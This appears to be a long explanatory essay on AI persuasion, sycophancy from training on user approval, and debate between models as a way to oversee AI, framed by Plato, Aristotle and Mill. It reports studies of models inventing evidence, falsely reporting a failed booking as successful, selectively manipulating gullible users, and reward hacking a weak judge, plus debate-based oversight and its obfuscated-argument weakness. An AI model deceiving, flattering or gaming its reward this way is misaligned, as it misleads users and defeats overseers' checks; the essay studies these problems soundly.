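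The researchers then told the standard model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it argued for the theories, the share of plainly false claims fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and its effect on belief fell to 4.6 points. When it argued against them, it still lowered belief by 11.0 points, which was not significantly less than before. The instruction made persuasion more of what Scott Alexander calls an asymmetric weapon, one that works better for the side that is right.

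Part of the difference arose because the model didn't try to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations in which it should have, and in those it often ended up arguing against the theory as it went through the facts. But even when it did promote the theory, it had only 64% of the standard model's effect, since an honest advocate has fewer arguments for a false theory.

Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theories rose, and it rose by about 5 points even when the model was instructed to be truthful. Scoring each claim for accuracy would not reveal whether the model had chosen only the true facts that favored one side.

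In their last experiment, Costello and colleagues gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. Three of them promoted the theories in most conversations. About 41% of the claims that Claude Opus 4.6 made for the theories were false, compared with 82% for Grok 4 and 89% for Gemini 3 Pro. Yet Claude raised belief the most, by 23.2 points, compared with 16.1 for Gemini. GPT-5.2 was also told to promote the theories but usually argued against them, and belief fell by 14.0 points. Companies can evidently build capable models that resist instructions to mislead people, but the other three models show that this doesn't happen automatically.

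### What accuracy costs during training

Costello and colleagues changed a model's instructions but not its reward. Wei and colleagues changed both. They told their prosecutor model which tactics were acceptable and which were forbidden, and in some versions they also trained it on examples of honest speeches before rewarding it for persuasion. These measures reduced the forbidden tactics at first, but the tactics soon came back. In some cases the model correctly listed the forbidden tactics in its written reasoning just before using them in a speech.

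They then changed the reward itself:

reward = final belief − initial belief − 0.3 × number of kinds of forbidden tactic used

The formula leaves out a small bonus for correct formatting. The 11 forbidden tactics included false information, threats and impersonating an authority. A juror who starts at 0.1 can move by at most 0.9, so using three kinds of forbidden tactic cancels even the largest possible gain.

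This penalty cut the number of forbidden tactics per trial by 56.7% for the smaller model and 55.3% for the larger. But it also made the training much less effective. The effect on the juror rose by only 27% for the smaller model and 26% for the larger. When Wei and colleagues rewarded persuasion alone, the effect rose by about three-quarters for the smaller model and more than doubled for the larger, though the starting instructions were slightly different.

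Honesty reduced persuasiveness less when the model first studied honest speeches by a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini. Forbidden tactics then fell by 72.1% and 60.5%, and the effect on the juror rose by 31% and 48.5%. This fits the free buses example, where accuracy reduces persuasiveness only a little if the model can find an accurate reply that persuades nearly as well. A model that has seen good honest speeches is more likely to find one.

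The penalty reduced coercion more than falsehood, perhaps partly because it applied only once to each kind of tactic. A prosecutor who had already invented one witness could invent five more without further penalty. A penalty for each false claim might have worked better.

Wei and colleagues also tried training the models to detect invented evidence. The models became nearly perfect at it, but still used almost as many forbidden tactics as before when the reward didn't depend on that ability.

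### Why accuracy falls

False claims may persuade people better than true ones, in which case rewarding persuasion directly rewards false claims. Or making more claims may be more persuasive, and a model that makes more claims makes more mistakes. Mistakes may also bring no advantage, but nothing prevents them because the reward doesn't depend on accuracy.

The experiments with people give little evidence that false claims persuade better. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the researchers told one model to use made-up information. Its share of false claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. This is a weak test because the increase was so small. Across the study's many conditions, though, those with more false claims were no more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise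 found that accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion.

The simulated trials seem to suggest the opposite, since false information was among the tactics most strongly associated with a change in the juror's belief. But logical argument was also associated with a change. The prosecutor had only a short list of real evidence, and once it had used that up, it could add claims only by inventing them. Its inventions may therefore have worked because they were additional claims, not because they were false.

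There is better evidence that persuasion depends on the number of claims. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions produced 22.1 claims per conversation, compared with 5.6 on average. The share of claims that were false also rose, from 16.0% to 29.7%. Making more claims would not raise this share if the models were equally reliable about each one, so they were also less reliable per claim, perhaps because they had run out of well-supported facts. Multiplying these averages gives roughly one false claim in a typical conversation and between six and seven in the most persuasive ones. With an error rate of 16.0%, the most persuasive conversations would have contained about three and a half.

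The strongest evidence is for the explanation that the reward ignores accuracy, which is compatible with either of the others. Wei and colleagues made forbidden tactics less common by penalising them, but not by only teaching the models to recognise fabrications. Many rewards for persuasion leave accuracy out. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes one that scored persuasion, emotion, politeness, coherence and avoiding repetition. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a model on situations that included healthcare and financial advice. They computed its reward from the simulated listener's internal state after each turn. Their model won full acceptance in 52.5% of conversations, compared with 25.8% for the best model without the training.

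Rewarding persuasion could still favour accuracy indirectly if someone in the conversation could expose mistakes. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) argues that, in debates between models, training to persuade can develop better reasoning than training on correct answers. However, the woman deciding about free buses heard only from the model, with no opponent to point out its mistakes.

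## Whether training a language model for user approval produces flattery

A persuader tries to change listeners' minds, while a flatterer agrees with them. An orator can do both in one speech, for example by praising the Athenians' courage before asking them to vote for war. Researchers can train a language model to do either, by rewarding it for changing people's minds or for getting users' approval.

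Researchers have spent several years trying to find out whether training language models for user approval makes them sycophantic. A model that agrees with a user is not always being sycophantic, because the user may be right.

### From votes to rewards

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, describe the usual way of training on human preferences:

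1. People read a user's message with two or more possible answers, and choose the answer they prefer.
2. Engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives every answer a score.
3. Engineers use these scores as the reward when they train the language model.

Engineers need the reward model because people can't read and score the huge number of answers that a language model writes during training. The Bradley–Terry formula, which can also rank chess players from the results of their games, connects the scores with the choices:

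P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B. If the scores are equal, the formula predicts that half the raters will choose A. As A's lead grows, the predicted share approaches 100%.

Suppose a user claims that his city's tap water is unsafe, and 60% of raters prefer the answer that agrees with him. To match their votes, the reward model must score that answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. This gap depends only on the votes, so the actual safety of the water can affect it only if raters know the truth and vote accordingly.

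Training can then exaggerate the raters' preference. Two in five raters preferred the answer that didn't agree with the user, but the one that agreed always gets the higher score. A model trained long enough on this comparison alone would almost always agree with the user, unless engineers limited how far training could change it.

A reward model can favour flattery even when most raters reject it. Suppose raters judge 100 pairs of answers, where one answer in each pair agrees with the user and the other corrects him. The table shows their votes and the reward gap that would match those votes.

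| The user's claim | Pairs | Raters prefer agreement | Reward gap in favour of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 80 | 72 times (90%) | 2.20 |
| False | 20 | 6 times (30%) | −0.85 |
| All claims together | 100 | 78 times (78%) | 1.27 |

If a reward model can distinguish true claims from false ones, it will learn the first two gaps and score an answer lower for agreeing with a false claim. Otherwise, it will learn only the last gap and reward agreement with false claims, even though the raters preferred a correction 14 times out of 20. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) warns of this danger in real data, where raters may prefer agreement for good reasons and a model may still learn that agreement is rewarded in general.

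### Early experiments

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all since replaced by newer models. The assistants praised the same argument more when the user said he liked it and less when he said he didn't. They often backed down from correct answers when the user asked whether they were sure. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 27%.

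To find out whether raters had encouraged flattery, Sharma and colleagues studied 15,000 pairs of answers that crowd-workers had compared for Anthropic. GPT-4 labelled how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, and the researchers measured how well each feature predicted the workers' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But workers were also more likely to choose truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

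Training also had mixed effects. Some kinds of sycophancy increased while Anthropic was training Claude 2 by reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began. When the researchers instead used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured became less common.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" took 266 misconceptions and compared convincing answers that endorsed them with answers that corrected them. Claude 2's reward model preferred the endorsement to a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually won, but for the hardest misconceptions it lost almost half the time. Human raters also usually chose the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These raters didn't hold the misconceptions and couldn't look anything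 up, so they presumably chose wrong answers because they didn't know better rather than because they enjoyed being told they were right.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of ignorance directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method described above). People had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long story, or ten minutes to judge a computer program it had written. After the model was trained, people approved of its work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, depending on the experiment, but the work was hardly more likely to be correct. In one version of the reading task, people accepted 70% of wrong answers after the training, compared with 47% before.

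This seemed to show that ordinary training for approval makes models more convincing without making them more correct. But *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) identifies serious faults in the experiments. The software had cut the stories so short that, for 86–88% of the questions, the language model didn't have enough text to work out the answer. The reward model wasn't given the stories at all. A model trained under these conditions can't learn to answer correctly, so it can raise its score only by making its answers more convincing.

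Chandna and colleagues then repeated one of the reading experiments with a newer language model and gave both models the full story. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the tests with human judges or the other two experiments, so those results may still hold, but the original study is now weak evidence about normal training.

### Training on users' own ratings

Chandna and colleagues accept that models can learn to mislead people to get good ratings. They distinguish paid raters, whose job is to judge answers, from users, who press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button after a conversation about their own lives. Micah Carroll, one of Chandna's coauthors, had already studied feedback from users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024).

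In that study, language models played the users and gave the ratings. The researchers started with a small Llama model that Meta had trained to behave safely, and repeatedly trained it on conversations that earned a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal, and strongly agreed with political opinions, however extreme. When a booking failed, it sometimes told the user the booking had gone through, or tried to talk them out of the trip.

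A model can learn such behaviour even when few users reward it. In one version of the experiment, only 2% of the simulated users gave good ratings for harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. The researchers had written signs of gullibility or dependence into these users' descriptions, so real people of this kind might be harder to identify. But a developer who tested such a model on typical users could easily miss the problem. Williams and colleagues also found that the model often did no worse on standard sycophancy tests after the training than before.

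Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) note in *Alignment Without Understanding* that human flatterers often have an audience who may ridicule them, whereas a chatbot usually talks to one person in private. A chatbot can therefore tell two brothers in the same quarrel that each is right. An Athenian orator couldn't have done this, because he had to give the whole Assembly the same speech, and the sailors would hear him flatter the farmers.

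### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it thought the changes together had weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thought the ratings had probably made the problem worse, but didn't say how much of it they had caused.

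Before OpenAI released the update, some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But the model's scores on the company's standard tests looked good, and no test required for release measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI released it because of these users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

In a shorter statement published a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. A user may rate an answer seconds after reading it, like the children in Socrates' story who judge the doctor by how the medicine tasted. If a chatbot tells a user that quitting his job is a brave decision, he won't know for months whether it was a good one.

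### What flattering advice does to users

Sycophantic advice can be bad for people who like it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a 2026 article in *Science* in which Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that sycophantic AI makes people less inclined to act for the good of others and more dependent on it.

Advice about quarrels shows how this might happen. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (Germani and Spitale, 2026) describes research on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Human commenters often said yes, while models of about GPT-4's generation tended to offer sympathy without mentioning the fault. Someone who gets the sympathetic reply may feel less need to apologise.

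Users' ratings are unlikely to correct the problem. Germani and Spitale describe a loop in which people find an agreeable chatbot friendlier, more helpful and more trustworthy, so they return to it, and the company has a reason to keep it agreeable. Recognising flattery may not help much either. Du and colleagues cite studies in which people enjoyed a computer's praise, and rated the computer more highly, even when they knew the praise was insincere.

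### Where sycophancy stands in 2026

Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta re-examined whether raters prefer agreeable answers, using three large collections of human choices. HH-RLHF, which Sharma and colleagues had analysed, comes from Anthropic's crowd-workers. Chatbot Arena comes from members of the public who compare models on a website. Community Alignment comes from raters in five countries, and its designers wanted it to reflect diverse values.

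| Collection | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Raters in all three collections preferred the more agreeable answer slightly more often than the less agreeable one, but most often the two answers were equally agreeable. In another 2026 paper, Cheng and colleagues found that preferred answers in four collections were slightly more sycophantic. The preference was also often strongest when the user was right, in which case it isn't a preference for flattery.

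Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment differ most when the user is wrong. When users made an unjustified claim about a moral or personal matter, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Companies may therefore be able to reduce flattery by changing who rates the answers and what the raters are asked to judge.

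Many companies now also use language models as raters, and these can introduce a bias of their own. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a version of Claude to write marking criteria for 20 admirable qualities, such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided corrections "even when the user is factually wrong." The researchers then trained a small Llama model on each set of criteria. On average, the resulting models wrongly agreed with users in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% when the criteria favoured the opposite quality. The difference was small, and the researchers had chosen qualities likely to produce it, but it was in the same direction for all 20.

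The effect was larger when a model had information about the user. Fourteen models received messages that invited wrongful agreement, first with no background and then with a paragraph describing the user. The description raised the rate of wrongful agreement in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. A description of somebody else made little difference, so the models seem to have been adapting to the particular user.

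Even without any description, the most resistant of the 14 models wrongly agreed in 0.2% of cases and the least resistant in 48%. Companies can evidently build assistants that rarely flatter people in tests like these, though the newest models tested date from early 2026 and later ones may behave differently. The messages were artificial, so these figures don't show how often people encounter flattery in ordinary use.

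On average, the models wrongly agreed with 34.2% of messages whose writers seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% of messages whose writers seemed open to it. Socrates said he would be glad to be refuted, and a user who tells a chatbot the same may get a more honest answer, though the people who most need correcting are probably the least likely to ask for it.

### Approval often follows from real help

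A defender of training for approval can say that people usually have good reasons for their ratings. They like code that runs and directions that get them to the station, so a model trained for their approval should usually learn to be useful, just as a doctor who wants grateful patients will normally try to cure them. Even after withdrawing its update, OpenAI described thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong.

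The corrected reading experiment is good evidence that aiming at approval is not corrupt in itself. Its reward model learned from people's preferences between answers rather than from a list of correct answers, yet training a language model to raise that reward made it answer correctly much more often.

However, accuracy rose only when the reward model could read the story. Without the story, training left accuracy at about the level of guessing. Plato's argument also depends on what the audience can check, and people who want advice about their own lives are poorly placed to check the advice they get. A man who asks whether he treated his brother fairly usually describes only his own side of the quarrel. He also hopes for a particular answer, and he may never find out whether the answer he got was right.

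Approval also becomes less reliable when training selects for it. Perhaps only one answer in a thousand wins approval by being charming and wrong. A user will rarely see such an answer by chance, but a process that searches thousands of answers for the highest approval score may find one every time.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether a reward model would choose sycophantic answers over truthful ones. For each of the hardest misconceptions, a model instructed to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 answers, and Claude 2's reward model picked the best one. It picked a sycophantic answer for about 75% of the misconceptions, while a judge that always preferred the truth would have done so for only about 25%. So for many misconceptions, the model had written a truthful answer, but the reward model scored a sycophantic one higher.

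### Does a flatterer need a motive?

Human flatterers usually want something, such as a promotion or a vote. Germani and Spitale argue against calling models sycophantic, because a sycophant acts for his own advantage, as even the Athenian sycophant did in bringing his lawsuits, and a model has no interests to advance. They prefer to call models "complacent", meaning that a model lets users' claims stand because its training favoured agreement. They hope this word will direct attention to developers, who do have motives.

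Other writers keep the older word, "sycophancy", but disagree about what it implies. Du and colleagues say that human sycophancy is strategic, whereas AI sycophancy results from training data, training objectives and design choices. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines AI sycophancy as a pattern in which a model single-mindedly pursues human approval, which is the sort of language Germani and Spitale want to avoid.

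They are right that agreement alone doesn't prove a motive, but "complacent" poorly describes some of the behaviour in these studies. A complacent assistant might fail to notice that a booking hadn't gone through. The model that Williams and colleagues trained falsely reported a successful booking, and it encouraged drug use only in users who would reward it for doing so. Complacency is also a human attitude, so the word shares some of the fault of the one it replaces.

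Germani and Spitale also assume, without testing it, that models have no goals. Williams and colleagues looked for evidence by giving their trained models a private space to write out their reasoning. Some of the reasoning was consistent with deliberate manipulation, but most of it was rationalization of whatever the training had rewarded. People with bad motives also rationalize, so the experiment doesn't settle whether the models had such motives.

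Fortunately, Plato's main argument doesn't depend on the answer. In its original form, an orator wants to win and chooses his words accordingly, but it also works if training does the selecting:

1. Training scores answers by how much people approve of them.
2. Training makes high-scoring answers more common.
3. People sometimes approve more of a pleasing answer than of one that would do them more good.
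4. So, where the two differ in this way, training makes the pleasing answer more common.

This version doesn't require anyone to want to please. An innkeeper who tried recipes at random and kept the ones that left the plates empty could end up serving too much honey in the same way. Plato's cook, who relies on experience alone, is similar. Step 3 is the weak point, because the evidence suggests that it is true of some people and some questions but doesn't support a general rule that people prefer flattery.

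Socrates also says that flattery passes itself off as care, which sounds like deliberate pretence. But a model can mislead a user without pretending, because the company presents it as a helpful assistant and the user naturally assumes that its praise means something.

A motive would matter more for predicting what happens after developers change the reward. If one kind of flattery stopped earning a high score, a model with a motive to please would look for another way to do it, while a model that only repeats what scored well might simply stop. When Williams and colleagues filtered out training conversations that another model had judged harmful, their model sometimes learned subtler forms of manipulation. A motive to please could explain this, but so could selection by ratings alone, because the filter removed only the manipulation it could detect and the rest still earned good ratings.

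Whatever we say about the model, the people who released the GPT-4o update had aims and made a choice. They knew their testers had doubts, but they released it because users liked it. Plato's original argument about a speaker who lets the audience's reactions decide applies unchanged to their choice.

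## Whether a contest between persuaders can serve the truth

A model trained to persuade or to please is usually the only one addressing its listener. In an Athenian court, a litigant's opponent also spoke, and had every reason to tell the jury what the litigant had left out. This suggests a reply to Plato, which is that the city can let speakers want only to win and rely on opponents, rules and judges to make their efforts useful.

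### Is truth naturally stronger?

A contest between persuaders serves the truth only if being right helps a speaker win. Aristotle, in *Rhetoric* (1355a), thinks it does, so he blames speakers who lose with truth and justice on their side. He thinks people have a good enough instinct for truth and usually reach it. An orator can argue either side of a question, he says, but the facts don't support both sides equally well, so the truth is nearly always easier to prove and to believe.

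The point about facts is more promising. A man who falsely claims to have spent the night on Aegina has to invent a boat, a bed and a host, any of which may conflict with something the jury knows, while an honest man only has to remember what happened. But this puts the liar at a disadvantage only if someone asks him about such details.

In some experiments, truth gave AI persuaders little advantage. Costello and colleagues found that a model without special instructions was about as good at arguing people into conspiracy theories as out of them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that when people had little confidence in their own answers, AI persuaded them of false claims as easily as true ones. False claims did relatively worse with people who were already confident of the truth, but few people were. Participants gave only 21% of their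 initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong. In one experiment, truth also gave AI persuaders a smaller advantage than it gave human ones.

So if truth has a natural advantage, it is a weak one when only one side speaks. Aristotle might accept this, since he was explaining why people with a good case should learn to argue it.

### Mill's case for opposed advocates

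In chapter 2 of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill calls it a pleasant falsehood that truth always triumphs over persecution. He still wants people to hear every side, because he thinks someone who knows only their own side of a case knows little even of that. Someone who can't answer the other side's reasons, he argues, has no grounds for preferring their own opinion.

Mill adds that one must hear the opposing arguments from people who believe them and do their utmost for them, not just from one's own teachers. This makes the wish to win useful. Gorgias's brother could give the patient some objections to surgery, but a rival doctor who wanted the patient to refuse would look much harder for them.

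Mill doesn't expect the advocates to learn much, and he admits that free discussion often makes partisans worse. He thinks the benefit goes to the calmer bystander who listens to both sides. He also thinks rival opinions often each hold part of the truth. If so, a judge who has to declare one side the winner may reject whatever the other side got right.

### Did reasoning evolve for arguing?

In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that the main function of human reasoning is to produce and evaluate arguments. People depend on what others tell them, but others may lie, so listeners check whether a speaker is trustworthy and whether his claim fits what they already believe. If they won't take his word for it, he can still convince them by starting from something they accept and showing that his conclusion follows. Mercier and Sperber think reasoning evolved because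 it made this possible.

The theory predicts that people will mostly look for reasons that support their own side, as an advocate does, and be better at finding fault with other people's arguments. It also predicts that they will reason best in a real disagreement. Mercier and Sperber's most striking evidence for this comes from a puzzle called the Wason selection task.

In a typical version of the Wason selection task, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other? Many people choose E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could break it. About 10% of people solve the puzzle alone, but in one experiment 80% of people working in groups solved it.

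When a group works on a problem, one member who understands it can usually convince the rest, a pattern psychologists call "truth wins". Mercier and Sperber deny that the others just defer to whoever seems cleverest, because transcripts of the discussions show that most people gave up their first answer only after someone had thoroughly convinced them it was wrong. Some groups found the answer even though no member had it at the start. Offering people money, by contrast, generally doesn't improve their reasoning.

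One person can demonstrate the answer to the card puzzle to another, which often isn't possible in a dispute about a war or a tax. The groups also weren't quite contests, since nobody gained anything by defending a wrong answer and each member judged arguments as well as making them. Mercier and Sperber also note that when everyone in a group already agrees, discussion tends to strengthen the shared opinion because nobody looks for objections.

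The philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes accepts part of their account, which they later developed in a book, but disputes much of the evolutionary story. In *The enduring enigma of reason* she questions whether reason is a separate module of the mind, whether people's bias towards their own side is an adaptation, and whether reason must have evolved at the level of individuals rather than groups. These are serious objections to the theory. But the experiment matters more than the evolutionary story for deciding whether disagreement can help people find the truth, because the groups solved the puzzle whether or not people evolved to argue.

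### Two models and a judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed using a contest to train AI. They were worried about questions too hard for people to check. If nobody can tell whether an answer is right, nobody can reliably reward right answers. They suggested the following game:

1. Two models receive the same question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
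3. A person, or a model trained to predict that person's verdicts, decides which of them said the most useful true thing.
4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

The judge may know far less than either model, so the method depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If the claim is true, a model trained to win should learn to tell the truth, because its opponent would expose any lie. They say only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a given setting.

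"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of someone asking two models where to go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second answers that an express service takes only two weeks. Each statement might have changed the judge's mind, so the debate should stop only when neither model can say anything that would change it again. If the first model had switched to Hawaii, it would have lost, because switching concedes that Alaska wasn't the best answer.

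An opponent also changes what a speaker has to achieve. Write H = 1 when the judge accepts an answer to question q. With one speaker, the answer succeeds if

∃x: H(q, x) = 1

which means that there is some statement x that convinces the judge. With an opponent who can reply once, it succeeds only if

∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1

which means that there is some x that still convinces the judge after every possible reply y. The single speaker needs a statement that sounds right, while the debater needs one that survives the best available objection.

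With more replies, a weak judge can settle harder questions. Suppose a model gives the number of primes below a million as 78,500, when it is 78,498. The judge can't count them, but he can require the model to give a count for each half of the range. If the total is false, at least one of these counts is false too, and the opponent points it out. The model must then split that half and give two more counts. After about 20 splits, the two sides disagree about a single number, and the judge can check whether it is prime.

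Irving and colleagues prove that a judge who can only do quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, a very large class of computational problems, by judging a contest between perfect players. If one player argued without an opponent, the judge could settle only problems in NP, whose answers can come with a short proof. They present this result as an analogy, since neither people nor trained models play perfectly.

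"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. Two debating programs saw the whole picture, and one argued for the true digit while the other argued for a false one. The judge, a third program, saw only the few pixels they revealed. With six pixels chosen at random, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six, it was right 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, its accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%.

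Neither program could fake a pixel, so the liar could mislead only by selecting true evidence, as Gorgias did when he named five survivors. Its opponent corrected for this by selecting evidence of its own. But the liar also had to name its false digit before play began. When the liar could change its answer during play, the honest program won only 74.4% of games with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

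### A story the judge has not read

Many later experiments replaced the picture with a text. Suppose that in a short story Anna sells her father's boat. The judge hasn't read the story and must decide whether she sold it for money or to keep her brother off the water.

The first model argues that Anna was thinking of money and quotes a line about a letter from the bank lying open on the kitchen table. The judge finds this convincing. The second model quotes an earlier sentence in which Anna pays off the loan, and another in which she hides her brother's oilskins before a storm. The first replies that she may have had other debts. The second challenges it to quote a line that mentions one, and the first can't. The judge decides, correctly, that Anna was thinking of her brother.

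The letter was in the story, and it would have been enough to convince the judge if the other model had stayed silent. The second model won because it had read the whole text and had something to gain by finding what the first had left out. The judge also had to know that the quotations were genuine. If either model could have made up a sentence, he would again have had to guess which of them sounded more honest.

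Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran debates of this kind. The debaters could read a story that the judges couldn't, and software marked which quotations came from it. Without a debate, model judges chose the correct answer from two options 48% of the time and human judges 60% of the time. After a debate, the figures rose to 76% and 88%.

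Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive, partly by having them write several arguments and use the one a judge model found most convincing. This made the judges more accurate. When one model addressed the listener without an opponent, the same kind of selection lowered the share of its claims that were true. The two results measure different things, the accuracy of the judge's verdict and the truth of the speaker's claims, but a defender of contests would expect an opponent to make this sort of difference.

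### When the debaters are only cleverer

Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions it. In experiments up to 2024, judges were less accurate with a consultant than with two debaters. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that when people played the consultant, judges made many of their mistakes because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

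However, these consultants argued for the wrong answer half the time. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found debate better than consultancy with model judges, but notes that having consultants argue for the wrong answer so often probably makes consultancy easy to beat. A harder test is whether judges do better after a debate than when answering alone. In that paper, they didn't do so consistently when the debaters' only advantage was being more capable than the judge, with no text to reveal.

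In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this harder case with newer models. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about little-known developments in science and technology, such as supersonic airliners. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. The 507 human judges, spread over five experiments, were not experts. The researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the general topic.

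Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, effectively no change. The debate result is encouraging, but the debate group started lower and so had more room to improve, and 57.6% isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy also rose from 50.6% to 58.4% on related questions that the debate hadn't covered. The paper presents this as a sign that the benefit carries over, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

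The model judges gave mixed results. In one set of tests, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall may be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also let panels of models discuss their verdicts. When the panel's models were alike, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. This is the reverse of "truth wins", although the pattern changed when the panels were diverse.

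The gap between Khan's 88% and Carro's 57.6% could have several causes, including different questions and judges. One plausible cause is that Khan's judges could rely on quotations from a text, while Carro's had to decide which of two confident accounts of supersonic aviation to believe.

### Training models to win debates

In most of these experiments, researchers used finished models and didn't train them on the judges' verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did train models on the verdicts, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. "Reward hacking" means raising the reward without doing the task better, and RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which another AI gives the reward.

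Researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on hard mathematics problems. The model wrote a solution, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In the debate version, the model also learned to play a critic that saw the solution and argued against it before the judge voted. The judge voted eight times. If six votes favoured the solution, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

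Without a critic, the reward kept rising while the solutions eventually got worse, because the model was learning to write wrong answers that the judge accepted. With a critic, the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones stayed about the same for much longer, and the model kept its gains. At its best, the model trained with a critic solved 74.7% of new problems, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the reward came from the correct answers.

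In early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was right, because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting the critic to 150 words, though they admit that some objections need more room. They think training models to debate will probably teach them to exploit the judge unless someone restricts them. Athenian courts similarly limited speakers with a water-clock, though perhaps for other reasons.

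This is good evidence that a model trained to win can stay answerable to the truth, at least in mathematics and with rules that the designers had to adjust. It doesn't show that the model has become honest in general. Buhl and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to establish before relying on debate to keep an AI researcher from sabotaging its employer's work:

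- the model has become good at debate;
- being good at debate means that it is mostly honest;
- it won't become much less honest once it is in use;
- the work it does can tolerate some errors.

Plato would have disputed the second item. Mathematics is a favorable place to test it because a wrong answer usually contains a mistake that someone can point to.

### Arguments too long to check

A debater can sometimes win with a false claim because nobody can find the error in its argument. Suppose a model falsely claims that a bridge is safe and supports this with 1,000 calculations, one of which contains an error that would take years to find. Its opponent may have good reason to think the bridge is unsafe but not know which calculation to challenge. If it picks one at random, it will almost certainly pick a correct one and lose. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

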